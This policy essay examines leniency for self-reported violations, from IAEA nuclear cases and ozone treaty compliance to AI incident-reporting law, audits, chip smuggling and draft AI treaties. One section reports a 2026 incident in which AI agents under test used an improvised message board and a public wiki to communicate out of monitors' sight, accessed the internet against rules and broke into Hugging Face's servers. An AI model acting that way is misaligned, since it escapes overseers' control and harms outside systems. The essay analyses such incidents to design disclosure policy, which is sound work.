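Libya's violation was far more serious. The country had been trying to develop uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained designs for a nuclear weapon. On December 19, 2003, its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that Libya would give up its weapons of mass destruction programs.

In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The resolution, attached to Kofi Annan's *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004), also commended Libya for its cooperation. Findlay explains that Libya, remembering what had happened to Iraq, wanted assurance that nobody would use the report to justify an attack. Other governments hoped that gentle treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate. The Board cannot tell the Council what to do, but the Council's five permanent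 members always sit on the Board and had at least gone along with the wording.

Libya also received large rewards. The United States lifted the sanctions it had imposed under a law aimed at Libya and Iran, and in 2006 removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. France signed an agreement with Libya on civilian nuclear cooperation. In January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council. Goldschmidt cites all this as proof that a report to the Council doesn't have to lead to punishment.

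The Board's resolution called Libya's decision "voluntary", but *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) calls it "induced". Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States, but by September 2003 Gaddafi seemed to be losing interest. In October the two countries, with Germany and Italy, diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying equipment for the nuclear program. Tobey argues that such intelligence work helped persuade the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed. The American invasion of Iraq that year may also have frightened Gaddafi, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the secret talks with the United States had begun under President Clinton, who left office two years before the invasion (Jentleson and Whytock, *Who "Won" Libya?*).

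Whether Libya confessed before detection depends on whose detection counts. The IAEA did not know about the American and British visits to Libyan weapons sites until the announcement. But the United States and Britain, two of the governments that could do Libya the most harm, already knew a great deal about its weapons programs.

### Iran received leniency too, for a while

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues. In November 2003 the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities and breached its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board could have sent the case to the Security Council but did not. A few weeks earlier, Iran had promised the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Britain that it would suspend uranium enrichment, sign an Additional Protocol and cooperate fully with the IAEA. The ministers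 had replied that this should allow the Board to resolve the matter.

In the summer of 2004, Iran said it would resume enrichment-related work. Another agreement followed that November and collapsed in 2005. That September, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, citing its "history of concealment". The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). South Korea voted in favor. The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council later imposed sanctions. Almost two decades later, the IAEA was still publishing new details about Iran's undeclared nuclear material, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025).

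### Did candor make the difference?

The six nuclear cases compare as follows:

| State | How the violation came to light | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | New government reported it | 100 milligrams of plutonium | Finding; Council informed |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Inspections and US intelligence | Undeclared plutonium production | Finding; Council called for compliance |
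| Iran, 2002–06 | Opposition group | Large concealed program | Finding after three years; sanctions |
| Libya, 2003–04 | Announcement after secret talks | Weapons program | Finding; Council informed; rewards |
| South Korea, 2004 | Partly confession, partly inspections | Small experiments | No finding |
| Egypt, 2004–05 | IAEA staff | Undeclared material and small experiments | No finding |

The size of the violation can't fully explain the pattern, because Libya escaped punishment for a weapons program. Alliance with the United States can't either, since Washington still listed Libya as a sponsor of terrorism when the Board commended it. Early confession doesn't explain the pattern, because Egypt went unpunished without one, while Romania confessed and still received a formal finding for a tiny amount of plutonium.

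The four states that escaped punishment all cooperated once the matter was open, and all had stopped the forbidden work or agreed to stop. Iran avoided a referral while it seemed to be doing the same. North Korea also had several chances to correct its declaration before the Board acted, but it refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites. However, cooperation may partly reflect the size of the violation, because a state with only a few old experiments to admit can let inspectors in more easily than one that still wants a bomb.

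If cooperation earns leniency even after a violation is exposed, a government has little reason to come forward early. Suppose that cooperating with inspectors does a government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and inconvenience, whether it confesses or is exposed. Obstructing them after exposure would do 100, so an exposed government would cooperate. With a 30% chance of detection, confessing does 10 units of harm, while staying silent and cooperating only if caught does an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Antitrust authorities avoid this problem by giving full immunity only to the first firm to report, and the US sanctions office avoids it by requiring disclosure before discovery, but the IAEA's Board has no such rule.

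Six cases are far too few to separate the effects of candor, cooperation, alliances and the size of the violation. They can only rule out simple claims, such as that leniency requires confession or that a serious violation always brings sanctions. The record also leaves out any government that broke the rules without getting caught, so it can't show how well staying silent works.

### Consistency or flexibility

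Goldschmidt thinks the Board set bad precedents by not finding South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance. Later violators can cite each exception in their defense. Iran claimed its referral had no legal basis because inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance" about Iran. Goldschmidt replies that the report on Libya hadn't used the word either, and calls for an official rebuttal.

Under Goldschmidt's proposal, the Board would treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance, unless it explicitly said otherwise. What the state did next would affect the penalty but not the finding. If the state had cooperated and corrected its mistakes, the Board could inform the Security Council without asking it to act, as it did with Libya. Goldschmidt wants the Board to do the same retroactively for South Korea and Egypt. For states that don't cooperate, Goldschmidt recommends a standing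 Security Council rule requiring them to suspend uranium enrichment and other sensitive work.

One objection to giving special reports automatic consequences is that officials might avoid writing them and mention violations only in the IAEA's annual safeguards review. Goldschmidt considers this unlikely, because the agency's credibility would suffer badly if a violation it had played down turned out to be part of a weapons program.

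Findlay prefers flexibility because many cases are ambiguous and small discrepancies can mean very different things. North Korea's undeclared plutonium turned out to be an early sign of a weapons program, while South Korea's experiments did not. Findlay also thinks that reopening the old cases would resemble double jeopardy, and that a Director General could get around the proposed rule by stating that a report was not about non-compliance.

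Findlay agrees with Goldschmidt that the Board should report violations to the Council more often, at least for information. They still disagree about who should decide what counts as a violation, and how much discretion those deciding should have. Goldschmidt's approach is more predictable for a government considering a confession. The first American antitrust leniency program was unpredictable and attracted few applicants. But predictable leniency also reduces the expected penalty for a violation, particularly if a state can wait to confess until inspectors are close to finding it.

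### Chemical weapons declared late

Two states joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and later declared weapons that they should have declared when they joined. In 2003 Albania reported about 16 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly mustard agent, that its former communist government had left in bunkers. Albania was not punished, and the United States paid for most of the destruction work. In 2007 Albania became the first country to finish destroying a declared stockpile, a few months after its deadline.

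Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 as part of its disarmament and declared a stock of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that the old government had not declared. OPCW inspectors examined the weapons in early 2012, and other countries helped to destroy them.

As in Romania, the new Libyan authorities had no reason to protect their predecessors. Their declaration revealed that Gaddafi's celebrated confession had been incomplete. For years, his government had benefited from confessing while hiding part of its arsenal, which inspectors had not found. Kaplow and Shavell would keep investigating violators who admit only to minor acts. Libya's case shows why inspectors may also need to keep checking those who admit to serious ones.

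### The Montreal Protocol lets states report themselves

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a formal procedure for self-reporting. A party that concludes it can't meet its obligations despite its best good-faith efforts may write to the treaty's secretariat and explain why. Another party or the secretariat can also raise the problem. A committee of ten parties then looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties. There, the parties can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the party's rights under the treaty, including those connected with trade.

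In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland warned that they would have trouble ending their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the deadline at the start of 1996. The committee treated the warning as a self-report. The parties supported international funding for Russia but tied it to better data and progress on a phase-out plan. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and Russia protested the restriction. With foreign money, Russia closed its last factories making chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known group of these chemicals, at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

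Aid of this kind is in effect a negative penalty, and some violators would not find confessing worthwhile without it. Governments may exaggerate their difficulties to get money, so the parties have to judge whether a state has really tried to comply and pay only as it makes progress.

Russia had little to lose by reporting itself. Its factories were not secret, and everyone would soon have noticed that it had missed the deadline. The parties also mainly wanted to help states that could not comply. The procedure is therefore a good model for missed deadlines and technical failures, but the Russian case is little evidence of whether a government would use it to reveal a secret program.

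### The lesson of Gaddafi's fall

In 2011 NATO countries intervened in Libya's civil war, and Western-backed rebels killed Gaddafi that October. In March, North Korea's foreign ministry had already described Libya's disarmament deal as a trick to make the country easier to invade. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also mocked Gaddafi that month for handing over Libya's nuclear program to the West.

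Both governments had other reasons to say this. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so events in Libya cannot have caused its program. NATO intervened because of Gaddafi's response to an uprising, and the IAEA and the Security Council had kept to the lenient terms of 2004. It is also uncertain whether keeping the nuclear program would have saved Gaddafi, because Libya was still far from having a weapon. Iran kept a nuclear program short of a bomb, and Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

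Still, a ruler deciding whether to disclose a weapons program is unlikely to care which institution kept its promises. Suppose the ruler values the lifted sanctions and better relations that disclosure would bring at 40, but giving up the program would raise the chance of a foreign-backed overthrow by 10 percentage points. If the ruler values survival at 500, the added risk is an expected loss of 50, so disclosure isn't worthwhile. An inspection agency can waive its own penalties, but it can't protect a government from other states. This would also limit what an agency could offer for disclosing a militarily useful AI system.

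The intervention may also have weakened the threat of punishment. Common Dreams (2013) reported that it had damaged relations among the great powers, and that Russia and China had since resisted Western efforts to act against Syria in the Security Council. If governments expect the Council to deadlock, they have less to fear from not reporting their violations.

Gaddafi's fate is less likely to deter a state from admitting a violation that does nothing to protect it. South Korea's old nuclear experiments and the forgotten chemical weapons in Albania's bunkers had no military value to their governments, so admitting to them did not make either country easier to attack.

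## Could AI companies be given leniency for reporting themselves?

A regulator can fine a company far more easily than an international body can punish a government, so a company gains more from leniency than a government does. But leniency can only reduce penalties that exist, and AI laws impose few so far. Their reporting rules mostly concern accidents and rarely give a company credit for admitting that it broke a rule.

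### What AI law offers now

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

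California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Most of the definition involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time to report. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 propose a national incident database meant for learning from harm, not for punishing whoever reported it.

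| | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Maximum fine for not reporting | Smaller fine for confessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not guaranteed |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million | No |
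| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| India's guidelines | Not binding | None | None | No fine to reduce |

The AI Act comes closest to leniency in its rules for national authorities, which fine companies for other breaches, such as misusing AI in hiring. These authorities are supposed to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. The separate article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't list this factor, so a leading developer can't tell how much, if at all, reporting itself would reduce its fine. Cartel members faced similar uncertainty under the EU's first leniency notice.

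SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records and protects certain employees who warn of serious dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal protection for outside evaluators three months before the state adopted SB 53. The report's key principles did not include reduced penalties for developers that report themselves.

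The United States has no federal duty to report AI incidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight, independent evaluation and reporting that was introduced on July 23, 2026.

Other countries have even less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 countries that have no leading AI developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. It also cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

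Reporting duties can also limit leniency. US agencies generally give credit only for voluntary disclosures, which excludes reports required by law. If an AI law copied that definition, each new reporting duty would leave fewer disclosures eligible for a reduced penalty. The law could avoid this by treating the incident and the violation separately. For example, a company would have to report that its model escaped a test environment, but it could still earn a reduced penalty by admitting that it had skipped a required safeguard.

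### A safe harbor for companies that audit themselves

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts to use confidential information to check leading AI companies' safety and security claims. The paper's glossary describes a safe harbor for disclosure. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it would receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. This is close to the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. A single AI developer is in much the same position as a polluter, because it has no accomplice who might confess first and may not know about its violation until it looks.

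Two of the conditions from earlier sections apply here together. As before, F is the full penalty, s the reduced one, p the detection probability, L + V the other losses from exposure, A the cost of an audit and v the chance that there is a violation to find. Auditing and confessing costs A + v(s + L + V) on average, while staying ignorant costs vp(F + L + V). The company will audit and confess if

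s ≤ pF − (1 − p)(L + V) − A/v.

Suppose the fine is 100, the chance of detection is 40%, L + V is 20, an audit costs 2, and there is a 25% chance of a violation. The limit is then 40 − 12 − 8 = 20, so the company needs a discount of at least 80%. If customers or insurers already insist on an audit, the last term disappears and the limit rises to 28.

L + V could easily be larger than this for an AI company, because correcting a violation may mean delaying a model while competitors release theirs. According to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees told executives they were worried about poor monitoring during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would be released on time. If L + V is 60 in the example, the limit falls to 40 − 36 − 8 = −4, and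 even immunity is not enough.

Audits also create evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a review showing a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond may help plaintiffs establish negligence. A regulator's promise of leniency doesn't protect the company from such lawsuits. Correcting the problem quickly helps, because the lack of a response makes the record so damaging.

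Developers can try to limit this risk through contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, suggests that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to let evaluators in, but it would also make it easier for the company to hide what they find. A regulator could offer the safe harbor only to companies that give up this option, or that promise to disclose any violation found before they withdraw.

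Brundage and colleagues hope that every leading developer will eventually undergo audits. If the law requires them, regulators will have to decide whether the resulting disclosures still deserve a discount on penalties. If regulators adopted an exclusion like the environmental policy's, for violations found through legally required monitoring, an AI company would get no reward for reporting what a required audit had found. Full immunity would be too generous if the auditor was going to report the violation anyway. A modest discount for reporting quickly would fit better, since the discount should shrink as the chance of detection rises.

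Brundage and colleagues discuss proposals to shield developers from liability if they submit to auditing, but warn against giving companies "something for nothing" in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They also think audits able to rule out deliberate deception are not yet feasible. Such a safe harbor can reward companies that want to find their own mistakes, but regulators therefore need other ways to catch companies that hide theirs.

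*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a different safe harbor, which would protect auditors and researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions when they test AI systems in good faith. This could also encourage self-reporting, because if outsiders can investigate more freely, they are more likely to find violations, and companies have more reason to confess before they do.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026, and when

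In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders responsible don't know about the message board |
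| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether its own data is affected |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Leniency could hardly have shortened the last step, because OpenAI disclosed its role one day after discovering it. But exposure was already likely by then, since Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI's speed doesn't show what it would have done if nobody else had been looking.

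The longer delay was inside OpenAI, between late May and July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A discount can't make executives report something they haven't heard about, but it might make them set up better internal reporting channels if the deadline depends on what employees know, as the environmental Audit Policy's 21-day limit does. Counted from late May, that limit would have expired in mid to late June, about three weeks before the break-in. But the deadline might have passed unnoticed, because the team that saw the activity may not have recognized it as a violation.

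OpenAI kept quiet for longer about another incident, in which agents doing ordinary web searches had used a German wiki as a message board. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found 15,000 edits by searching the open web. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported on September 5 that the company had known for weeks but kept the incident secret during the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) believes OpenAI knew even before that breach, partly because computers at the company had visited the wiki just before the agents' activity stopped.

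OpenAI told the public that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behavior, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. It did not immediately answer questions about why it had waited. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

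Leniency should be able to shorten this kind of delay, because the people who knew could have decided to disclose. But OpenAI had little to gain from a reduced penalty. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required the company to disclose such incidents. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. The rules may not have covered the earlier incident either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raises the possibility that Europe's law does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for that breach.

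Suppose a company in this position faces no fine, would lose 20 in reputation if the incident became public, and thinks there is a 30% chance of that if it stays silent. Its expected loss is 6 if it stays silent and 20 if it discloses, and leniency can't change this because there is no fine to reduce. If the law adds a fine of 100 for not reporting, the expected loss from silence rises to 0.3 × (100 + 20) = 36, so the company discloses even without leniency.

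Leniency becomes useful when the report would also reveal a violation. Suppose the company had ignored a required safeguard and faced another fine of 30 for that. Disclosing would then cost 50, while staying silent would cost 0.3 × (100 + 30 + 20) = 45, so the company would keep quiet despite the duty to report. Reducing the safeguard fine from 30 to 25 would be enough to make disclosure worthwhile. In this example, most of the incentive to disclose comes from the duty to report.

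Mowshowitz thinks disclosure of rogue AI activity must be mandatory, and the OpenAI case supports this view. He also told OpenAI that now was the time to reveal any other incidents, or face much harsher criticism later. This offer resembled an amnesty, but as a commentator he could threaten only criticism.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published accounts in July 2026 of agents taking unauthorized actions against real systems and people during tests, according to Schwab and colleagues. Once one organization has disclosed an incident, others may expect less criticism for disclosing theirs, or may think that journalists and researchers are now more likely to discover them. Regulators could then offer a short amnesty for past incidents, provided they have new reporting rules ready to enforce when it ends.

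### Chip smuggling and the race to confess

Antitrust leniency is a better model for chip smuggling, which usually involves several companies. A distributor sells advanced AI chips to a front company, a freight forwarder ships them with false papers, and an intermediary abroad passes them on to the real buyer. Every participant has evidence against the others, so an authority can offer immunity to the first one to confess. If a company has four partners and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

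The US export control agency, BIS, already creates a weak version of this race to report first, because one participant's confession can make the others ineligible for a discount. But the first company to report may still have to pay half the base penalty. If the base penalty were 100, reporting first would then save the company 50, while immunity would save it 100. If American prosecutors and export officials offered immunity jointly, the first company would also know that it was safe from both.

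The race to confess has limits. The final buyer may be in a country that won't punish it, so it has little to fear from being reported and no reason to confess. A distributor that believed the front company's story hasn't joined a conspiracy, so the disclosure rules for honest mistakes suit it better. Leniency could also make some one-time smuggling deals safer for the participants by letting one threaten to report a partner who cheats, as Buccirossi and Spagnolo found for bribery.

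An AI developer could also have accomplices, such as a cloud provider that helps it split a training run across several data centers to stay below a legal limit on computing power. In such cases, regulators should offer immunity to whichever company reports first. The right leniency program depends on how a company broke the rules as well as on what kind of company it is.

### Waiving penalties for honest mistakes

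Most AI incidents will probably be accidents, and aviation has the best-known model for reporting unintentional mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the reports go to NASA, which can't punish them.

A pilot who strays into restricted airspace, for example, can report it to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. NASA removes the pilot's name from the report and returns a dated receipt. If the FAA discovers the violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot produces the receipt. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The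 FAA must also not have found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence against pilots, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

Unlike a confession to an antitrust or environmental agency, a report to NASA doesn't expose the person who makes it, so p, the chance of detection, stays the same. With a penalty of 100 and a 1% chance of detection, the waiver is worth 1 on average. That is too little to persuade a cartel member to confess, but it is enough for a pilot if filling in the form is less of a burden than a penalty of 1.

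The drawback is that the FAA doesn't learn who broke the rules. It gives up some enforcement in return for information about hazards, such as a confusing chart that leads many pilots to make the same mistake. NASA has received more than two million reports, but that number doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented or how many pilots would have reported without the waiver.

An AI version could collect the near misses that SB 53 and the AI Act leave out, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage. A body with no power to issue fines would receive the reports and warn other developers about the method of escape. But keeping reports anonymous would be much harder than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers, so a detailed description of an incident could easily reveal whose model was involved. The rule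 against using the report as evidence would therefore matter more than removing the company's name.

Regulators would also have to decide when a mistake stops being inadvertent. Constantin writes that OpenAI saw its models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. The first escape was clearly unintended. But a company that knows about an escape and continues the same test without fixing the cause is no longer making an inadvertent mistake, and a waiver modeled on aviation shouldn't cover what happens next.

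Aviation also shows that protection from the regulator's penalties isn't enough, because employees may still fear their employer. Brundage and colleagues describe internal surveys of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

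A simple duty to report may work well without leniency when accidents are hard to hide. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with a database that relies on the media. The database had 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, with none in 57% of the months and an average delay of 170 days. The mandatory reports were complete enough to calculate accident rates per mile. But unlike a collision, an agent's misbehavior inside a company's servers usually has no witnesses, so it may be easier to hide.

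### Paying employees to inform

Employees are often the only people outside management who could reveal a developer's violation. Laws can encourage them to report by protecting them from retaliation, as SB 53 does for some employees, and by offering rewards. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would set up a program at BIS to pay people who report export violations. They would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected.

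Rewards like these could make companies confess sooner. Suppose 20 people at a company know about a violation, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 33%. If rewards raise each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. With a fine of 100 and other losses (L + V) of 30, the highest reduced penalty that the company would accept rises from about 13 to about 53. A company certain to pay the halved fine should therefore take BIS's half-price offer if the rewards exist, but not otherwise.

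Companies in a smuggling chain already have a reason to report before one another, and rewards for individuals add to the pressure because a warehouse worker could report first. A single developer has no partner companies to race against, but rewards would give it a reason to report before one of its employees does. Brundage and colleagues think rewards might also help auditors, who can't easily tell whether a company has shown them everything. Someone who knows what the company left out might come forward for the reward.

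The size of the fine limits the reward. A reward of 30% of the maximum fine under SB 53 would be $300,000, which may not tempt an AI researcher with valuable shares in the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites evidence that people are more likely to be dishonest as a group when they share the gains, and suggests that a rising company valuation could have this effect. Employees who own shares also bear part of L, the cost of exposure, so most of them would need a larger reward or a moral reason to report.

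Leniency for the company can also reduce or eliminate an informant's reward. If a company's fine falls from 100 to 50 because it confessed, a reward of 30% of the fine falls from 30 to 15, and with immunity it falls to zero. An employee who expects this has a reason to go to the government before telling management, which leaves the company no time to investigate. An AI law could give the company a grace period to report itself after an employee reports internally, like the US Justice Department's 120 days, and calculate the reward from the fine before leniency. The government would then need a separate fund for rewards when the company pays nothing.

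Companies may respond by telling fewer people. If only five employees know about the violation in the example, a 5% chance for each gives a total chance of 23%, which is less than the original 33%. Engineers can't fix a problem they don't know about, but a company that is breaking the rules on purpose may accept that drawback.

### What an agreement would require of national law

An AI company usually operates in many countries, and immunity in one of them is worth little if the others use its confession to fine it. Suppose five countries would each fine a company 100 for the same violation, and there is a 20% chance that all of them find out. Staying silent costs the company 100 on average. If it confesses and receives immunity from one country, but the other four charge the full amount, confessing costs 400. If all five instead charge self-reporters 20, confessing costs 100, the same as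 silence, so the company is willing to confess and the fines deter violations as much as before.

The parties would therefore have to recognize each other's leniency in some form. The simplest rule, that immunity from one government binds all the others, would let a company confess to the most lenient government and let a government protect its own leading developer by granting immunity without investigating. It would be safer for the parties to agree on common conditions for leniency and a common cap on penalties for companies that meet them. A party could refuse to apply the cap if the company's home government had not properly investigated.

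This would require more of some countries than others. The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, as Schwab and colleagues note, so most parties would give up fines against foreign companies. They might accept this in exchange for information they couldn't otherwise get. An agreement could entitle them to a copy of each disclosure, perhaps with trade secrets removed.

Companies would also need a common marker that every party accepts. Without one, a developer could face deadlines of five days in Europe, 15 days in California and, from January 2027, 72 hours in New York for the same event. The marker, a short notice to one office, could meet all of these deadlines, with a full account due later. In smuggling cases, it would also show which company confessed first. Accident cases need no queue, so the marker would only prove that the company had reported on time.

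In many countries, there is nowhere to send such a notice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Schwab and colleagues found that required reports often go through channels created for other purposes. The agreement would first have to require each party to name an authority that can receive reports, keep them confidential and pass them on.

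National law would also have to limit how others can use a disclosure. A party could bar the company's statement as evidence in private lawsuits and prosecutions for unrelated offenses, as the European Union does for cartel confessions in damages cases. Victims could still sue and prove their case with other evidence. Without this protection, L could be so large that no discount would make reporting worthwhile. But an agreement that kept the incident itself secret would be hard to defend. Fortune quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, who wants the law to ensure that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company it comes from. The authority could publish the facts after a short delay while protecting the company's statement.

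Finally, the parties would have to agree on who can't have immunity. A company that planned a violation shouldn't be able to benefit from it and then escape punishment by confessing. If the company had no accomplices, denying it immunity does little harm, because the authority can still offer a smaller reduction in the penalty. But in a smuggling chain, all the important participants acted deliberately, and excluding them all would end the race to report first. For these cases, the rule should exclude companies that forced others to take part, as European antitrust law does, and require the company that wins immunity to hand over its profits from the smuggling.

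Repeated violations are harder to define for AI than for most industries. The agents at OpenAI rebuilt their message board within days of losing it, and several incidents could come from the same flaw in a model's training. If the authority counted each incident as a repeat, a company that had disclosed one would lose its leniency for the others and have a reason to hide them. The agreement could avoid this by counting a violation as a repeat only if it began after the company had disclosed the earlier violation and had time to correct the cause.

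## Could an AI agreement offer leniency to governments?

Governments could break an AI agreement themselves, for example by training a forbidden model in a military data center or by not declaring some of their chips. Few international AI rules exist so far, but the United States and China have begun to discuss how to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

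Before further talks in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

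Whether a government sends an alert depends partly on what it expects to happen afterward. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into the computers of a Chinese hospital, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A quick warning from the US government could help the hospital limit the damage, but it would also give the Chinese government a reason to demand compensation or impose sanctions. The two governments could agree that an alert is not an admission of fault, and that neither will punish the other for something it first learned from an alert.

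This would be a modest form of leniency for accidents. Leniency for violations requires rules that a government can violate, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Such rules can be found only in drafts.

### Do the drafts reward confession?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the full text of a possible agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Parties would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's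 H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

The draft protects individuals who report violations. Parties may not fire, threaten or prosecute whistleblowers in retaliation, and must offer them and their families asylum. The draft is less clear about what happens to a researcher who took part in forbidden work and then reported it, because it does not distinguish punishment for the report from punishment for the work.

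Each party must also set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries", meaning forbidden results that researchers find by accident, and share the reports with the technical body. The same article requires penalties for researchers who deliberately do forbidden work, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller penalty for those who come forward.

The draft agreement requires a government that discovers an oversized training run on its territory to halt and report it. The Executive Council can respond to a violation with extra monitoring, a demand to give up AI hardware, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation that parties take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. The draft does not provide for a milder response if the government reported itself.

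Two provisions of the agreement come close to offering leniency. Under the first, Protective Actions must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, or once the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware involved. Under the second, a state that withdraws from the agreement can help everyone avoid the use of force by cooperating, which includes giving up its large chip clusters. Both provisions reward a state for stopping, and the reward is the same whether the state confessed or stopped only after getting caught.

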